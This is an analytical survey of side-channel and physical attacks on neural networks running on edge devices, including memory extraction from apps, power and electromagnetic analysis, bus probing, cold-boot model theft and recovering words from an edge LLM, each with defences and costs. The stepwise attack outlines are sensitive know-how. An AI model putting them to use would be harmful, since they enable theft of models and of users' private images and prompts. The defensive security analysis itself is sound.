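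The largest well-known study is *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), which covered 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of the apps that used machine learning, 41% didn't protect their models at all. The researchers extracted models from 66% of the protected apps with fairly simple methods, running each app and searching its memory for the decrypted model. If that share holds for all protected apps, an attacker could copy the models of about 80% of apps that use machine learning (41 + 0.66 × 59).

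These figures are five years old and cover only Android. They may overstate the commercial damage, because some apps contain free public models, and understate the exposure, because a more determined attacker would presumably get past some of the remaining protection.

*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (2024) sorts published attacks and defences by their assumptions about the attacker. It also tests well-known research projects on models from real products and finds a gap between research and practice. It examines how reproducible the projects are and how much computation and power they use, both of which matter for adoption on phones.

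A phone's owner has more access to an app's model than a malicious app on the same phone does. Phone operating systems normally stop one app from reading another's private files and memory, so a malicious app needs a flaw such as LeftoverLocals or a way around that separation. The owner can copy the app package and, with full control of the phone, also read the app's memory. An attacker can get the owner's access by installing the app on their own phone.

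### Defences against timing and cache attacks

A program runs in constant time if an observer can't tell its inputs apart by how long it takes. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) turns this into a test, in which a program leaks if two inputs produce statistically different distributions of running times. To pass, a developer has to replace every operation whose time varies, or pad it to take as long as its slowest case. Hardware can remove some of this variation. One of the three chips that Maji and colleagues tested always takes 32 cycles for a division, which closed a leak that the other two had.

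Constant-time code loses the speed gained by skipping zeros, and it doesn't hide the architecture. A developer could also hide the architecture by delaying answers so that they all take the same time. A 7.8-millisecond network that always answers after 15 milliseconds looks like a larger one, but the device handles about half as many pictures in the same period. Maji and colleagues also warn that statistical analysis of power measurements can succeed against code that resists timing attacks.

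Yan and colleagues recommend partitioning the cache to defend against cache attacks. Some Intel processors can reserve parts of the outermost cache, which all cores share, for particular programs, so an attacker can't displace the victim's data there. This would stop the version of Cache Telepathy that uses Prime+Probe on that cache, but not the attack by Weiss and colleagues, which uses a cache inside a single core. The owner can block the latter attack by preventing two programs from sharing a core, which reduces performance by 25 to 35%, according to a figure Weiss and colleagues cite.

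Changing the multiplication library helps less. Yan and colleagues considered simplifying how the library divides matrices into blocks, but this makes the attack only slightly harder, and not using blocks at all would make the program very slow. Isakov and colleagues describe another option, which is to run small decoy layers alongside the real ones. Decoys confuse an attacker who records which functions the program calls, but not one who measures overall timing or watches the data cache.

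The simplest remedy is the one for uncleared memory, which is to erase it after each program, before another can run. One AMD driver erased local memory as a separate job, so an attacker's program could run between the victim's program and the erasure.

### Defences for the model file

Encrypting the model file stops someone who only unpacks the app, but not someone who reads the memory while the app is running. The key also has to be stored on the device or sent to it over the network.

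A trusted execution environment protects the model by decrypting it only inside a protected part of the processor. Isakov and colleagues warn that running a whole network there may be very inefficient. One proposal they cite leaves most of the arithmetic to a faster, untrusted processor and uses the protected part to keep the user's data private and check the results. The untrusted processor still needs the model's weights to do the arithmetic, so this approach doesn't by itself protect the model.

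A developer can instead keep only some layers inside. If 45 of 50 layers remain outside, a thief copies those and trains replacements for the other five, using the device's answers as labels, which is much less work than training a student from scratch. The choice of layers therefore matters. If the developer started from a public network and retrained only the last few layers, the first 45 were never secret, and the valuable part is small enough to protect.

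The attack through Intel's energy counters shows that even a network that runs entirely inside an enclave can leak its weights. Restricting access to the counters would stop an ordinary app, but it would help less against the machine's owner, who controls the operating system and is one of the people an enclave is supposed to keep out.

Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid decryption. Isakov and colleagues estimate that this would take 100 to 1,000 times the normal running time, so a camera that now processes a picture in 33 milliseconds would need between 3 and 33 seconds.

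## What do power and electromagnetic measurements reveal?

A chip's power use can vary with the numbers it processes even when its running time is constant. Multiplying 3 by 5 and multiplying 200 by 117 may both take one clock cycle, but they change different numbers of bits inside the chip. An attacker who measures power use or electromagnetic emission precisely enough can detect part of that difference and use it to recover weights and pictures.

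### Why switching bits leak

A chip represents each bit by a voltage. To change the bit, it has to charge or discharge a tiny capacitance, which draws a small current from the power supply. A bit that keeps its value draws almost none. Currents also produce magnetic fields, so a coil near the chip picks up much the same information as a probe on the power supply. (With a stronger coil, an attacker can send pulses into the chip to cause errors, but here he only measures.)

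The attacker needs a way to predict power use from data, and two simple models, Hamming weight and Hamming distance, do this well enough. The Hamming weight of a number is the count of ones in its binary form, so 13 (1101) has a Hamming weight of 3. The Hamming distance is the count of bits that change when one number replaces another, so replacing 13 (1101) with 11 (1011) gives a Hamming distance of 2. According to *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), the Hamming weight usually fits values that travel over a bus, while the Hamming distance fits values that a chip overwrites in a register.

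In a neural network, the most useful register is the one that holds a neuron's running total:

s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j · x_j.

An attacker who knows the input x_j and the total so far can predict the new total, and therefore the power use, for each guess at the weight w_j. The attacker can then find the weights one at a time instead of guessing a whole layer at once.

### What a single trace shows

A trace is the series of measurements recorded during one run. In simple power analysis, the attacker recognises operations from the shape of one or a few traces, by eye or with a trained classifier. This mostly reveals the architecture.

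Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a 3-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics processor's power cable. The processor finishes each step of the network before starting the next, so the signal drops sharply between steps. One classifier identified the type of each step, such as a convolution or a ReLU, and others estimated its dimensions. A final calculation adjusted these estimates to make the layers' dimensions compatible. The attacker could recover the full structure of large networks, including ResNet101, from a single query without knowing what the input picture showed.

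The signal depended on the kind of operation, not the numbers being processed, so this sensor could not have recovered weights. For a clear signal, the attack also needed the processor to handle many pictures at once, typically 64 to 96 for large photographs. A camera that processes one frame at a time would give a weaker signal.

Most attacks on the architecture also assume an ordinary design, often with square filters. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks. On a 224×224-pixel image, a 2×2 filter needs 198,916 multiplications and a 1×4 filter needs 198,016, less than half a percent fewer. Their traces look almost alike, so an attacker who considers only square filters would mistake the 1×4 filter for a 2×2 one. A closer look showed a slight difference in timing. The researchers also distinguished 3×4 from 4×3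 filters, which need exactly the same number of multiplications. An unusual filter shape therefore makes the attacker's search longer but doesn't hide the architecture.

### Finding a weight by correlation

Recovering a network's weights requires many traces. The attacker runs the device on known inputs, predicts the power use for every candidate weight, and picks the candidate whose predictions best match the measurements. Researchers call this correlation power analysis, or correlation electromagnetic analysis if the attacker measures electromagnetic emissions with a coil.

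Suppose a weight is 3, 5 or 7, and the attacker measures the chip's power use as it multiplies the weight by the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 11. The register holds zero before each multiplication, so the product's Hamming weight, the number of ones in its binary form, predicts the power use. For example, a weight of 5 and an input of 11 give 55, or 110111 in binary, which has a Hamming weight of five.

| Input | Prediction for 3 | Prediction for 5 | Prediction for 7 | Measured power |
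|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16.4 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 19.9 |
| Correlation with measured power | −0.20 | 0.997 | 0.79 | |

The units of power don't matter, because correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. The best match is 5, but 7 also scores fairly high, which can easily happen by chance with only four measurements.

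The method can fail to distinguish a weight from its double, because doubling a binary number moves all its ones one place to the left without changing how many there are. In the example, a weight of 10 would give the same four predictions as 5. The attacker can often tell such weights apart by using the Hamming distance once the register contains a total from earlier weights.

Real measurements are much noisier. Averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of measurements, so if the noise is 100 times as large as the effect of one bit, the attacker has to average about 10,000 measurements to reduce the noise to the size of that effect.

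### From microcontrollers to commercial accelerators

In 2019, Batina and colleagues used both kinds of analysis on microcontrollers in an attack called CSI NN. They identified the layers and activation functions, worked out the number of neurons from how long each layer took, and then recovered weights by correlation. The survey by Horváth and colleagues lists 7 recovered bits for each 32-bit weight. The chips ran at 20 and 84 MHz and performed one operation after another, so each multiplication appeared at a separate point in the trace.

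When an attacker tries to recover one weight from a parallel accelerator, the other simultaneous multiplications add noise to the measurement. If the 168 processing elements of Eyeriss worked on unrelated data, the other 167 together would cause about 13 times as much variation as the targeted one. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator. The attack recovered filters with one input channel and one output channel, but already had more difficulty with two channels.

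Attackers have moved on to commercial hardware. Several attacks recovered 8-bit weights from FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure). *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them worked on AMD-Xilinx accelerators with an encrypted design. The TPUXtract attack recovered the architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the number and size of a layer's filters) from Google's Edge TPU. Researchers have also recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2.

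### BarraCUDA

BarraCUDA targets the graphics processors in Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. The attacker has unlimited physical access to the device but cannot exploit flaws in its software. The attacker also knows the network's architecture and inputs, and owns a second, identical device. To recover 8-bit weights, the attacker must also choose the inputs.

The attack has four steps:

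1. The attacker reads the compiled program to find out in what order the processor adds up its products.
2. He runs a network of the same architecture on his own device and changes one weight at a time. This shows him where to place the coil and at what moment each weight affects the signal.
3. He records the target device while it processes many inputs, then shifts the traces so that the same operation falls at the same point in each. The processor's clock is unsteady, so this step takes a long time.
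4. He correlates the traces with the predictions for each candidate. For 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, there are 35,330 candidates.

Horvath and colleagues tested this on EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier for small devices. The table also shows how long the last step would take for a network with 5 million weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
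| Collecting traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5 million weights on one machine | 57 years | 48 years |
| 5 million weights on 1,000 machines | 21 days | 17 days |
| Parameters in fact extracted | 9,564 | 316 |

The researchers therefore extracted about 0.2% of such a network on the Nano and 0.006% on the Orin Nano. They filled the networks with random numbers instead of training them, and this choice turned out to matter. They say they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

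The 1,000-machine figures are optimistic because the attacker must recover the weights in each filter one after another. The largest filters in ResNet-18 have 4,608 weights, so a single filter would take 19 days at 6 minutes per weight, unless several machines split the candidate values for each weight.

On the Orin Nano, the weights in deeper layers are also harder to recover than those in the first. In the deeper layers, the processor adds four products in one instruction, so the attacker would have to guess four 8-bit weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. They can avoid this if three of the four inputs are zero. ReLU produces many zeros, but the attacker has to find or construct inputs that put them in the right places.

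### Why a whole model is much harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found that deeper layers need more traces. BarraCUDA's developers, three of whom worked on this study, had expected no such increase. The study simulated an attacker who receives the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running total, without noise. Fewer than ten such traces are enough to recover a key of AES, a standard cipher, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight exactly in an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

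The study gives two reasons. First, correlation works only if the data vary, and a trained network reduces variation as it turns thousands of pixels into a few classes, so some weights in deep layers receive almost the same input every time. The attacker can partly compensate by using realistic pictures instead of random pixels and by choosing, for each weight, the position in the picture where its input varies most.

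The second reason is rounding. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit floating-point format can only represent numbers spaced about 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8, adding 0.100 or 0.101 gives the same stored result, 8.1015625. An attacker can't use that input to distinguish two weights that lead to these products, even with perfect measurements. Rounding shouldn't affect 8-bit accelerators that add exact integers, but the lack of variation still can.

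However, an attacker rarely needs to recover every bit. Qaiss and colleagues used 5,000 noise-free traces to obtain a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original. VGG-11, with 11 layers, took 20,000 traces. For ResNet-18, with 21 layers to extract, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation alone cost more than 5,000 dollars. The number of traces needed increased mainly because of depth rather than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights.

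A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network by about a hundredfold. At a noise level based on BarraCUDA's real measurements, a network's first layer alone required more than 10 million traces. As far as Qaiss and colleagues know, nobody has extracted all the layers of a realistic trained model from an edge device in this way.

These results greatly weaken the case that power analysis threatens whole commercial models today, but extracting part of a model still helps an attacker. In the study's tests, attackers who recovered more layers needed less data to train the rest, and their adversarial examples worked better on the original model.

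*Kraken* (2026) presents attacks on graphics processors that are more efficient than earlier ones. It also shows that a language model running on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, causes measurable leakage in the far field, meaning well away from the chip. This is a proof of concept for the leakage, and the paper does not demonstrate theft of the model's weights from that distance.

### Recovering the user's picture

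The attacker can also try to recover the input. A picture has far fewer secret values than a network has weights, and he doesn't need all of them to recognise a face. But he usually gets only one trace of each picture, because the person in front of the camera moves between frames.

In 2018, Wei and colleagues recovered images from the power use of an FPGA accelerator running a convolutional network. In their survey, Horváth and colleagues report that the attack recovered the object's silhouette and estimates of 8-bit pixel values. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the attacker had to know the image's dimensions and the network's architecture, but not its weights.

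A silhouette is the easier target because power use rises with the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change from one value to the next. When a filter slides across a blank wall, few bits change because each pixel resembles the previous one, but many change at once at the edge of a person. If a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, the changes between neighbours are 0, 0, 8 and 0 bits. The attacker can use the resulting bursts of power to reconstruct the person's outline.

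Later attacks use generative networks, which learn to produce pictures from traces. The attacker trains one on known pictures and their traces from a device he owns, then gives it traces from the victim's device. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to electromagnetic measurements of Google's Edge TPU and reconstructed input images processed by several network architectures. This shows that an accelerator with a fixed schedule can still leak the user's picture.

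A generative network can also invent details. If the attacker trained it only on faces, it will tend to produce a face even from a poor trace. A convincing picture is therefore weaker evidence of who was at the door than it appears, unless researchers carefully compare it with the original.

On FPGAs, the attacker may not need any instruments. In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) reconstructed images and audio with voltage sensors built from the FPGA's own circuits. The accelerator's power use makes the supply voltage fluctuate across the chip, so a circuit elsewhere on it can record the fluctuations. The attack worked on different copies of the hardware and under changing conditions. The attacker must be able to load their own circuit onto the victim's chip, which is plausible on a shared FPGA but not on a sealed doorbell camera.

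Someone who controls training can increase the leakage on purpose. Meyers trained networks so that a passive observer could infer the output label from their power use, without changing the hardware. A developer who buys a trained network may therefore install a leak that an inspection of the chip won't find.

### Recovering words from a language model

Language models on home devices also leak information through their emissions. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured the emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5 while it ran the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Unlike the cache attacks on language models, this attack doesn't require a program on the victim's machine.

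Before writing a token, the model summarises the text so far in 2,048 numbers, called its hidden state. It then multiplies them by a table with one row for each of its 128,256 possible tokens. This step takes about 22.5 milliseconds, long enough for a detailed recording. The attacks use it in three ways:

- A classifier picks the word from a fixed list of 50 medical and other private terms. It was right 97.2% of the time.
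- A second network estimates the hidden state from the trace. The attacker multiplies it by the table, which is public, and ranks all 128,256 tokens. This identified 94.3% of the words used in training. For other words, the correct token was among the first 100 in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54.
- A third network uses the estimated hidden state to reconstruct the meaning of the user's prompt.

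A median rank of 54 out of 128,256 is a serious leak, but to recover readable text, the attacker would still have to use context to choose among dozens of candidates for each word.

The experiments were also easier than a real attack. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and every reply was a set word followed by the secret one. An extra signal from the board marked when the important step began, though the researchers don't assume that a real attacker would have it. For the 50-word test, they split a single collection of 120,750 traces into training and test sets, so the 97.2% result doesn't show how well the classifier would work on a different board.

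### What the attacker had to open

Opening a product's case is much easier than opening a chip's package, and published attacks differ in which of these they need.

| Attack | Place of measurement | What had to be opened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacks on embedded processors, as described by Maia and colleagues | At the chip | In some cases, the chip package |
| Maia and colleagues | Near a power cable | Neither the chip nor the graphics card |
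| Horvath and colleagues | Between capacitors on the board | The heatsink, but not the chip package |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Underside of the board, below the processor | Nothing on a bare board |
| Meyers | Inside the FPGA, with its own circuits | Nothing |

The Jetson boards had to be cooled by a fan instead of their heatsink. A customer can easily make this change at home, but a visitor can't make it without being noticed. A finished product based on a Raspberry Pi would usually have a case, which the attacker might have to open to place the coil.

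The 2019 scheme doesn't fit these attacks perfectly. Under it, an attacker with a physical side channel doesn't need access to the circuit board, but BarraCUDA's attacker places a coil on the board. Board probing isn't quite the right category either, because he doesn't read or drive any wires. Meyers's attacker needs no physical access, so his attack fits better under software side channels, like attacks that read a processor's own power counters.

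### Defences and their costs

Shielding weakens the electromagnetic signal, and added noise forces the attacker to record more traces. Nvidia responded to BarraCUDA by recommending that users prevent physical access. These measures help protect a device's owner from a visitor but do little to protect the model's developer from the owner, who can remove a shield.

Masking splits each secret value into random parts. To protect a weight of 5, the chip might draw the random number 83 and store 83 and −78. It multiplies the input by each part separately, so neither power measurement alone depends on the weight. This at least doubles the number of multiplications. If they take up most of the running time, a network that takes 56 milliseconds per picture would take at least 112 on the same hardware. ReLU adds more work, because the chip has to determine whether the total is negative without combining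 the parts. Effective masking usually requires custom circuits, as Kurian and colleagues note, so a manufacturer can't add it to accelerators it has already sold.

Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order. With the nine weights of a 3×3 filter, the multiplication the attacker wants occurs at the expected moment in only a ninth of the traces. The correlation falls to a ninth, and because the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker needs roughly 81 times as many. Ten days of recording on the Jetson Nano would become more than two years. Adding up all nine moments in each trace reduces the increase to about nine times, or 90 days of recording. Shuffling has less overhead than masking because the number of multiplications stays the same, but choosing a random order takes some time and can disrupt planned memory transfers.

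Horvath and colleagues recommend shuffling for the Jetson boards, but Kurian and colleagues write that it is incompatible with modern graphics processors and TPUs because these work in parallel. This objection seems too broad for the Jetson boards, since BarraCUDA depends on the boards adding to each running total in a fixed order. It is more convincing for the Edge TPU, whose users can't change the order of its operations.

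To make the attack harder with almost no extra work for the chip, Horvath and colleagues suggest starting each running total with the neuron's bias instead of zero. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker must then guess the bias and the first weight together, which means about 4.3 billion possible pairs instead of at most 65,536 values. This defense doesn't suit the 8-bit version on the Orin Nano, where the bias has a different format from the running total.

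Kurian and colleagues designed a defence for Edge TPUs that people already own. The developer trains several versions of every layer, making their weights as different as possible while ensuring that any combination still gives correct answers. For each picture, the device picks one version of each layer at random. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible networks. Accuracy changed by less than 1%.

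The Edge TPU can't skip unused versions, so for convolutional layers it computes all of them, multiplies the unwanted results by zero and adds everything up. Model size and running time therefore grow linearly with the number of versions. Three versions would roughly triple MobileNet v2's running time from 2.4 to about 7 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a camera. Memory can be a bigger problem. A 4 MB model fits in the chip's 8 MB of memory, but three versions need 12 MB, so some of the weights would have to cross the circuit board for every picture.

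Kurian and colleagues measured the leakage by comparing traces recorded with one fixed input to traces recorded with random inputs. A standard statistical test gives a score t for the difference, and engineers treat values above 4.5 as evidence of a leak. In the most diverse configuration, the score stayed below 4.5 for most but not all of the network.

A low score doesn't prove that the device is safe, since t grows with the square root of the number of traces. A score of 4 becomes about 8 if the attacker records four times as many. The test also examines each moment in the trace separately, and *Kraken* introduces higher-order attacks on neural networks, which exploit statistical relationships that such a test can miss. The defence makes extraction harder, which may be enough when extracting even an unprotected network takes millions of traces.

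## What does access to the circuit board add?

An attacker with access to the circuit board may be able to read the weights from the wires between the chips, instead of working out each weight from thousands or millions of power traces. In the simplest board-probing attack that Isakov and colleagues describe, the attacker runs one inference and records the unencrypted model as it crosses the memory bus.

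A bus running at 1 gigabyte a second carries all 25 MB of an 8-bit ResNet-50 in 25 milliseconds. BarraCUDA would need about half a century on one machine to extract a network with a fifth as many weights. The attacker can record a different part of the network each time the device processes a picture, because the weights stay the same. If the network fits into the accelerator's own memory, it crosses the bus only at start-up, so he has to restart the device to record it. He still has to find out which bytes belong to which layer, which is easy if the file format is public.

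The same wires may carry the user's picture. An attacker who sends signals over them can also feed his own inputs to the accelerator, which would bypass any software that limits or checks queries, such as the PRADA defence.

### What encryption leaves visible

A designer can keep the model encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the accelerator. An attacker recording the memory traffic then sees only encrypted data, but can still tell a layer's input, weights and output apart by the order of reads and writes, and see how large each one is.

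Suppose that a convolutional layer with 8-bit values reads 200,704 bytes of input and 73,728 bytes of weights, and writes 401,408 bytes of output. Let the input measure H × H with C channels, the output H′ × H′ with C′ channels, and the filter K × K. Leaving out the small biases, the attacker has three equations:

H²C = 200,704

H′²C′ = 401,408

K²CC′ = 73,728

Eliminating the channels gives K = 3HH′/3,136. All these numbers are whole, so K must be a multiple of 3. The attacker can rule out layers whose filter moves more than its own width at each step, because they would skip pixels. This leaves four candidates with filters up to 12 pixels wide. The last column assumes an accelerator that does 500 billion multiply-accumulates a second.

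| Input | Output | Filter | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56×64 | 56×56×128 | 3×3 | 1 | 0.46 ms |
| 112×112×16 | 56×56×128 | 6×6 | 2 | 0.46 ms |
| 224×224×4 | 56×56×128 | 12×12 | 4 | 0.46 ms |
| 112×112×16 | 112×112×32 | 12×12 | 1 | 1.85 ms |

If the layer takes about half a millisecond, the attacker can rule out the last row. Of the other three candidates, only the 3×3 filter is common in published networks, and it is correct here. Choosing it assumes the designer followed convention, so an attacker who stopped here would be wrong if the designer had used a 6×6 filter. A more careful attacker would also check which candidates fit the neighbouring layers, then train the ones that remain.

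### From one layer to a whole network

In their 2018 attack, Hua, Zhang and Suh applied this reasoning to every layer of AlexNet and trained all 24 architectures that remained. Accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. The original reached 57.3%, and three of the alternatives did slightly better. An attacker who wants a working product therefore doesn't need to identify the true architecture.

For SqueezeNet, a smaller network built from eight similar modules, the count was 329 combinations, or only nine if all the modules have the same design. Three rounds of training were enough to tell weak candidates from strong ones, compared with about 70 rounds for the original.

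When an accelerator doesn't store zeros, the traffic also reveals weights. The attacker looks for the input at which a neuron's output becomes zero. Maji and colleagues did this with running times, but here he only has to count the data written, which he can do even if they are encrypted. If a neuron computes ReLU(wx + b) with w = −2 and b = 30, the accelerator writes less data once x reaches 15, so he concludes that w/b = −1/15.

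The attacker learns each weight only relative to the bias, but the next layer can compensate for a ReLU neuron's unknown scale.

*CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina and colleagues' paper on the microcontroller attack, points out that Hua's team measured memory traffic through a hardware trojan they had added themselves. The Hua team's results are therefore good evidence of what memory traffic reveals, but not of how easily an attacker can record it on a finished product.

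Many accelerators also keep some data on the chip for reuse, so the traffic doesn't always match the size of a layer. The attack in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) exploits the pattern of reuse. It recovered the full architectures of well-known convolutional networks on two common types of accelerator, one that holds weights in place and one that holds running totals in place.

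### DeepSniffer

Graphics processors are harder to read in this way. One convolution can run as more than ten small programs, called kernels, and a typical network needs between 65 and 1,500 kernels. Caches also absorb part of the memory traffic. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack called DeepSniffer that handles these difficulties with techniques from speech recognition.

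An attacker with access to the circuit board records how long each kernel runs, how much it reads and writes, and how long ago an earlier kernel wrote the data it reads. A recurrent network, trained on randomly generated architectures, turns this series into a list of layers. It can identify an unclear layer from the layers around it, much as a speech recogniser does with words, because network designers follow habits, such as putting a ReLU after a convolution and almost never placing a fully connected layer directly after one. The attacker then connects the layers by matching the addresses that one writes and another reads, and works out their dimensions from the amounts of data read and written.

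Hu and colleagues measured the error rate as the number of layers to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers. It was about 0.08 on random networks, 0.02 on VGG-16, 0.04 on ResNet-34 and 0.13 on a large network designed by automated search. Without context from neighbouring layers, the error rate on complex networks rose to 0.5.

The next experiment tested how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker fool the network. The target was ResNet-18, and an attempt counted as a success only if the network gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The attacker prepared each adversarial example on four substitute networks.

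| Substitute networks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A mix of other designs | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Architectures recovered from the traffic | 75.9% |

The gain is large, but the fairest comparison is probably with the 43%, because ResNet is a popular family and an attacker without access to the board might well guess it.

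Hu and colleagues collected their traffic data with Nvidia's profiling software on a K40, a graphics processor for servers and workstations, instead of attaching a probe to a bus. They assume that an attacker could record the same traffic from the memory bus and from PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the graphics processor. On many newer graphics processors, the memory sits inside the package, where a probe can't reach its bus.

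### Freezing the memory

In 2021, Won and colleagues published DeepFreeze, the cold-boot attack that Isakov and colleagues had expected in 2019. It needs no probe, and the equipment costs less than 10 dollars.

The target was a Raspberry Pi Model B+ running a network on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. While the network is running, the attacker cools the Pi's memory to about −30 °C by spraying it with a can of compressed gas for cleaning electronics. He then swaps the memory card for his own and restarts the Pi. The start-up code clears one of the processor's caches but not the main memory, so the attacker's software can copy whatever is still there. Afterwards he puts the original card back, and the device works as before.

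The attack reads the host's decrypted copy of the model without touching the accelerator, so it doesn't show that the stick's own memory is vulnerable. For the same reason, a developer can't prevent the attack by encrypting the model file or choosing a more secure accelerator.

The attack works much better at lower temperatures. The attacker recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C and 99% at −20 °C, but only 62% at −10 °C. Random guessing would get about half the bits right. Repeating the attack hardly helps, because the errors tend to fall on the same bits each time.

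The architecture file is structured text, so software can find and correct its errors much as a spelling checker would. Won and colleagues recovered the architecture in all 100 attempts on each of six small image classifiers. Weights are harder to check. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is harmless, but flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38, which can ruin the whole output.

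Trained weights usually lie between −5 and 5, so the attacker can spot a value outside that range and halve it until it falls inside. In this example the result is 4, which is still wrong but far less harmful. With 0.04% of the weights in error, this crude repair kept the relative loss of accuracy at or below 0.5%.

Earlier cold-boot attacks had much higher error rates. Won and colleagues simulated one in which 1% of the 1 bits flipped to 0 and 0.1% of the 0 bits flipped to 1. The relative loss of accuracy reached 70%, which would take a network from 80% to 24%.

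They repaired these copies by distillation, training each damaged copy on the original device's outputs for unlabelled pictures. With 10,000 pictures from a different collection, the relative loss fell to between 3% and 8%. For one network, with a tenth of the original training data, distillation starting from the damaged weights left a loss of 3.6%, compared with 34% when they kept only the architecture and trained new weights.

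The copies also respond to adversarial examples much as the originals do. In a test on one small network, about 98% of the examples made for the original also fooled a low-error copy. For a badly damaged copy that had been repaired, the share was 82% to 89%, depending on how much the examples changed the pictures. An attacker would need examples made for the copy to fool the original. These figures suggest that they often would, but don't measure transfer in that direction.

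### Encrypted servers and what they mean for edge devices

One earlier study put the cost of recording a modern memory bus at about 170,000 dollars. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded one for less than 1,000 dollars with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They built an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an old logic analyser record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the disclosure came weeks after two others.

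The attacked servers encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. When a program signs a message, it first fills a table with intermediate values and later looks some of them up. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the program writes it. When an entry crosses the memory bus again, the attacker recognises it, and its position in the table reveals part of the secret key.

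In this way, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel processors use for attestation, a signed statement that a program is running inside a trusted execution environment. They could then sign false statements. They also ran work without protection on an Nvidia graphics processor while still passing Nvidia's own check. They did not read a neural network's weights from the graphics processor.

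The attack's low price is the result that applies best to edge devices. Designers can no longer assume that only a well-funded laboratory can record a fast bus. But the attackers also controlled the server's operating system, and used it to place the data they wanted on the one memory channel they could observe and to push that data out of the caches. The owner of a locked camera may not have such control. Many small devices also have memory chips soldered to the board, with no socket for an interposer.

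The attack also works less well on weights than on keys. Weights don't change during inference, so the attacker sees the same encrypted block each time and has no table of known values to compare it with. Activations are more exposed, because a block of zeros at a given address is encrypted the same way for every picture. If a layer stores many zeros, an attacker might use this to see which parts of a scene have changed. Nobody has demonstrated this on an edge accelerator.

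AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because its protection doesn't cover physical attacks. This is defensible for a server in a guarded data centre, but for an edge device it leaves out the main attacker, who bought the product and has physical access to it.

### What encryption costs

Designers of ordinary processors can encrypt memory with a performance loss of about 5%. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, found that encryption reduced a simulated graphics processor's performance on matrix multiplication by 45 to 54%. A hardware encryption engine handled about 8 gigabytes a second on average, so the simulated processor's six engines could supply about 48 gigabytes a second, while its memory could deliver at least 160.

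This gap shouldn't be a problem for a doorbell camera. The ordinary memory buses that Zuo and colleagues list carry between 6 and 26 gigabytes a second, and a small device may need far less. Power is the tighter limit, because an engine in their comparison draws hundreds or thousands of milliwatts, while Google's whole accelerator module runs MobileNet v2 on 1,400 milliwatts. A slower engine would presumably draw less.

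In counter mode, the chip computes a pad from a secret key, the address and a counter, and combines it with the data. The counter goes up with every write, so the same data are encrypted differently each time, which removes the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. The chip can prepare the pad while it waits for data from memory, but it also has to fetch the counters. In the simulation, this extra traffic made counter mode slower than simple encryption unless the chip had a very large counter cache.

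SEAL, a design by Zuo and colleagues, stores each counter next to its data and encrypts only part of the network. It ranks the weights by importance and leaves the least important ones, and the corresponding activations, unencrypted. The performance loss fell to 5–7%. In their tests, an attacker who could read the unencrypted part was no better at copying the network or preparing adversarial examples than one facing a fully encrypted network.

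Those tests measure the secrecy of the model, so they don't show whether the readable activations reveal the user's picture. Lee and colleagues also caution that lower-overhead defences without full encryption often lack a theoretical guarantee. A better attack could therefore invalidate SEAL's result without breaking any cipher.

### Detecting changes on the bus

Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from altering data. In counter mode, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit after decryption. For example, an 8-bit weight of 5 is 00000101 in binary, and flipping its first bit gives −123. The attacker can do this without knowing the weight's value.

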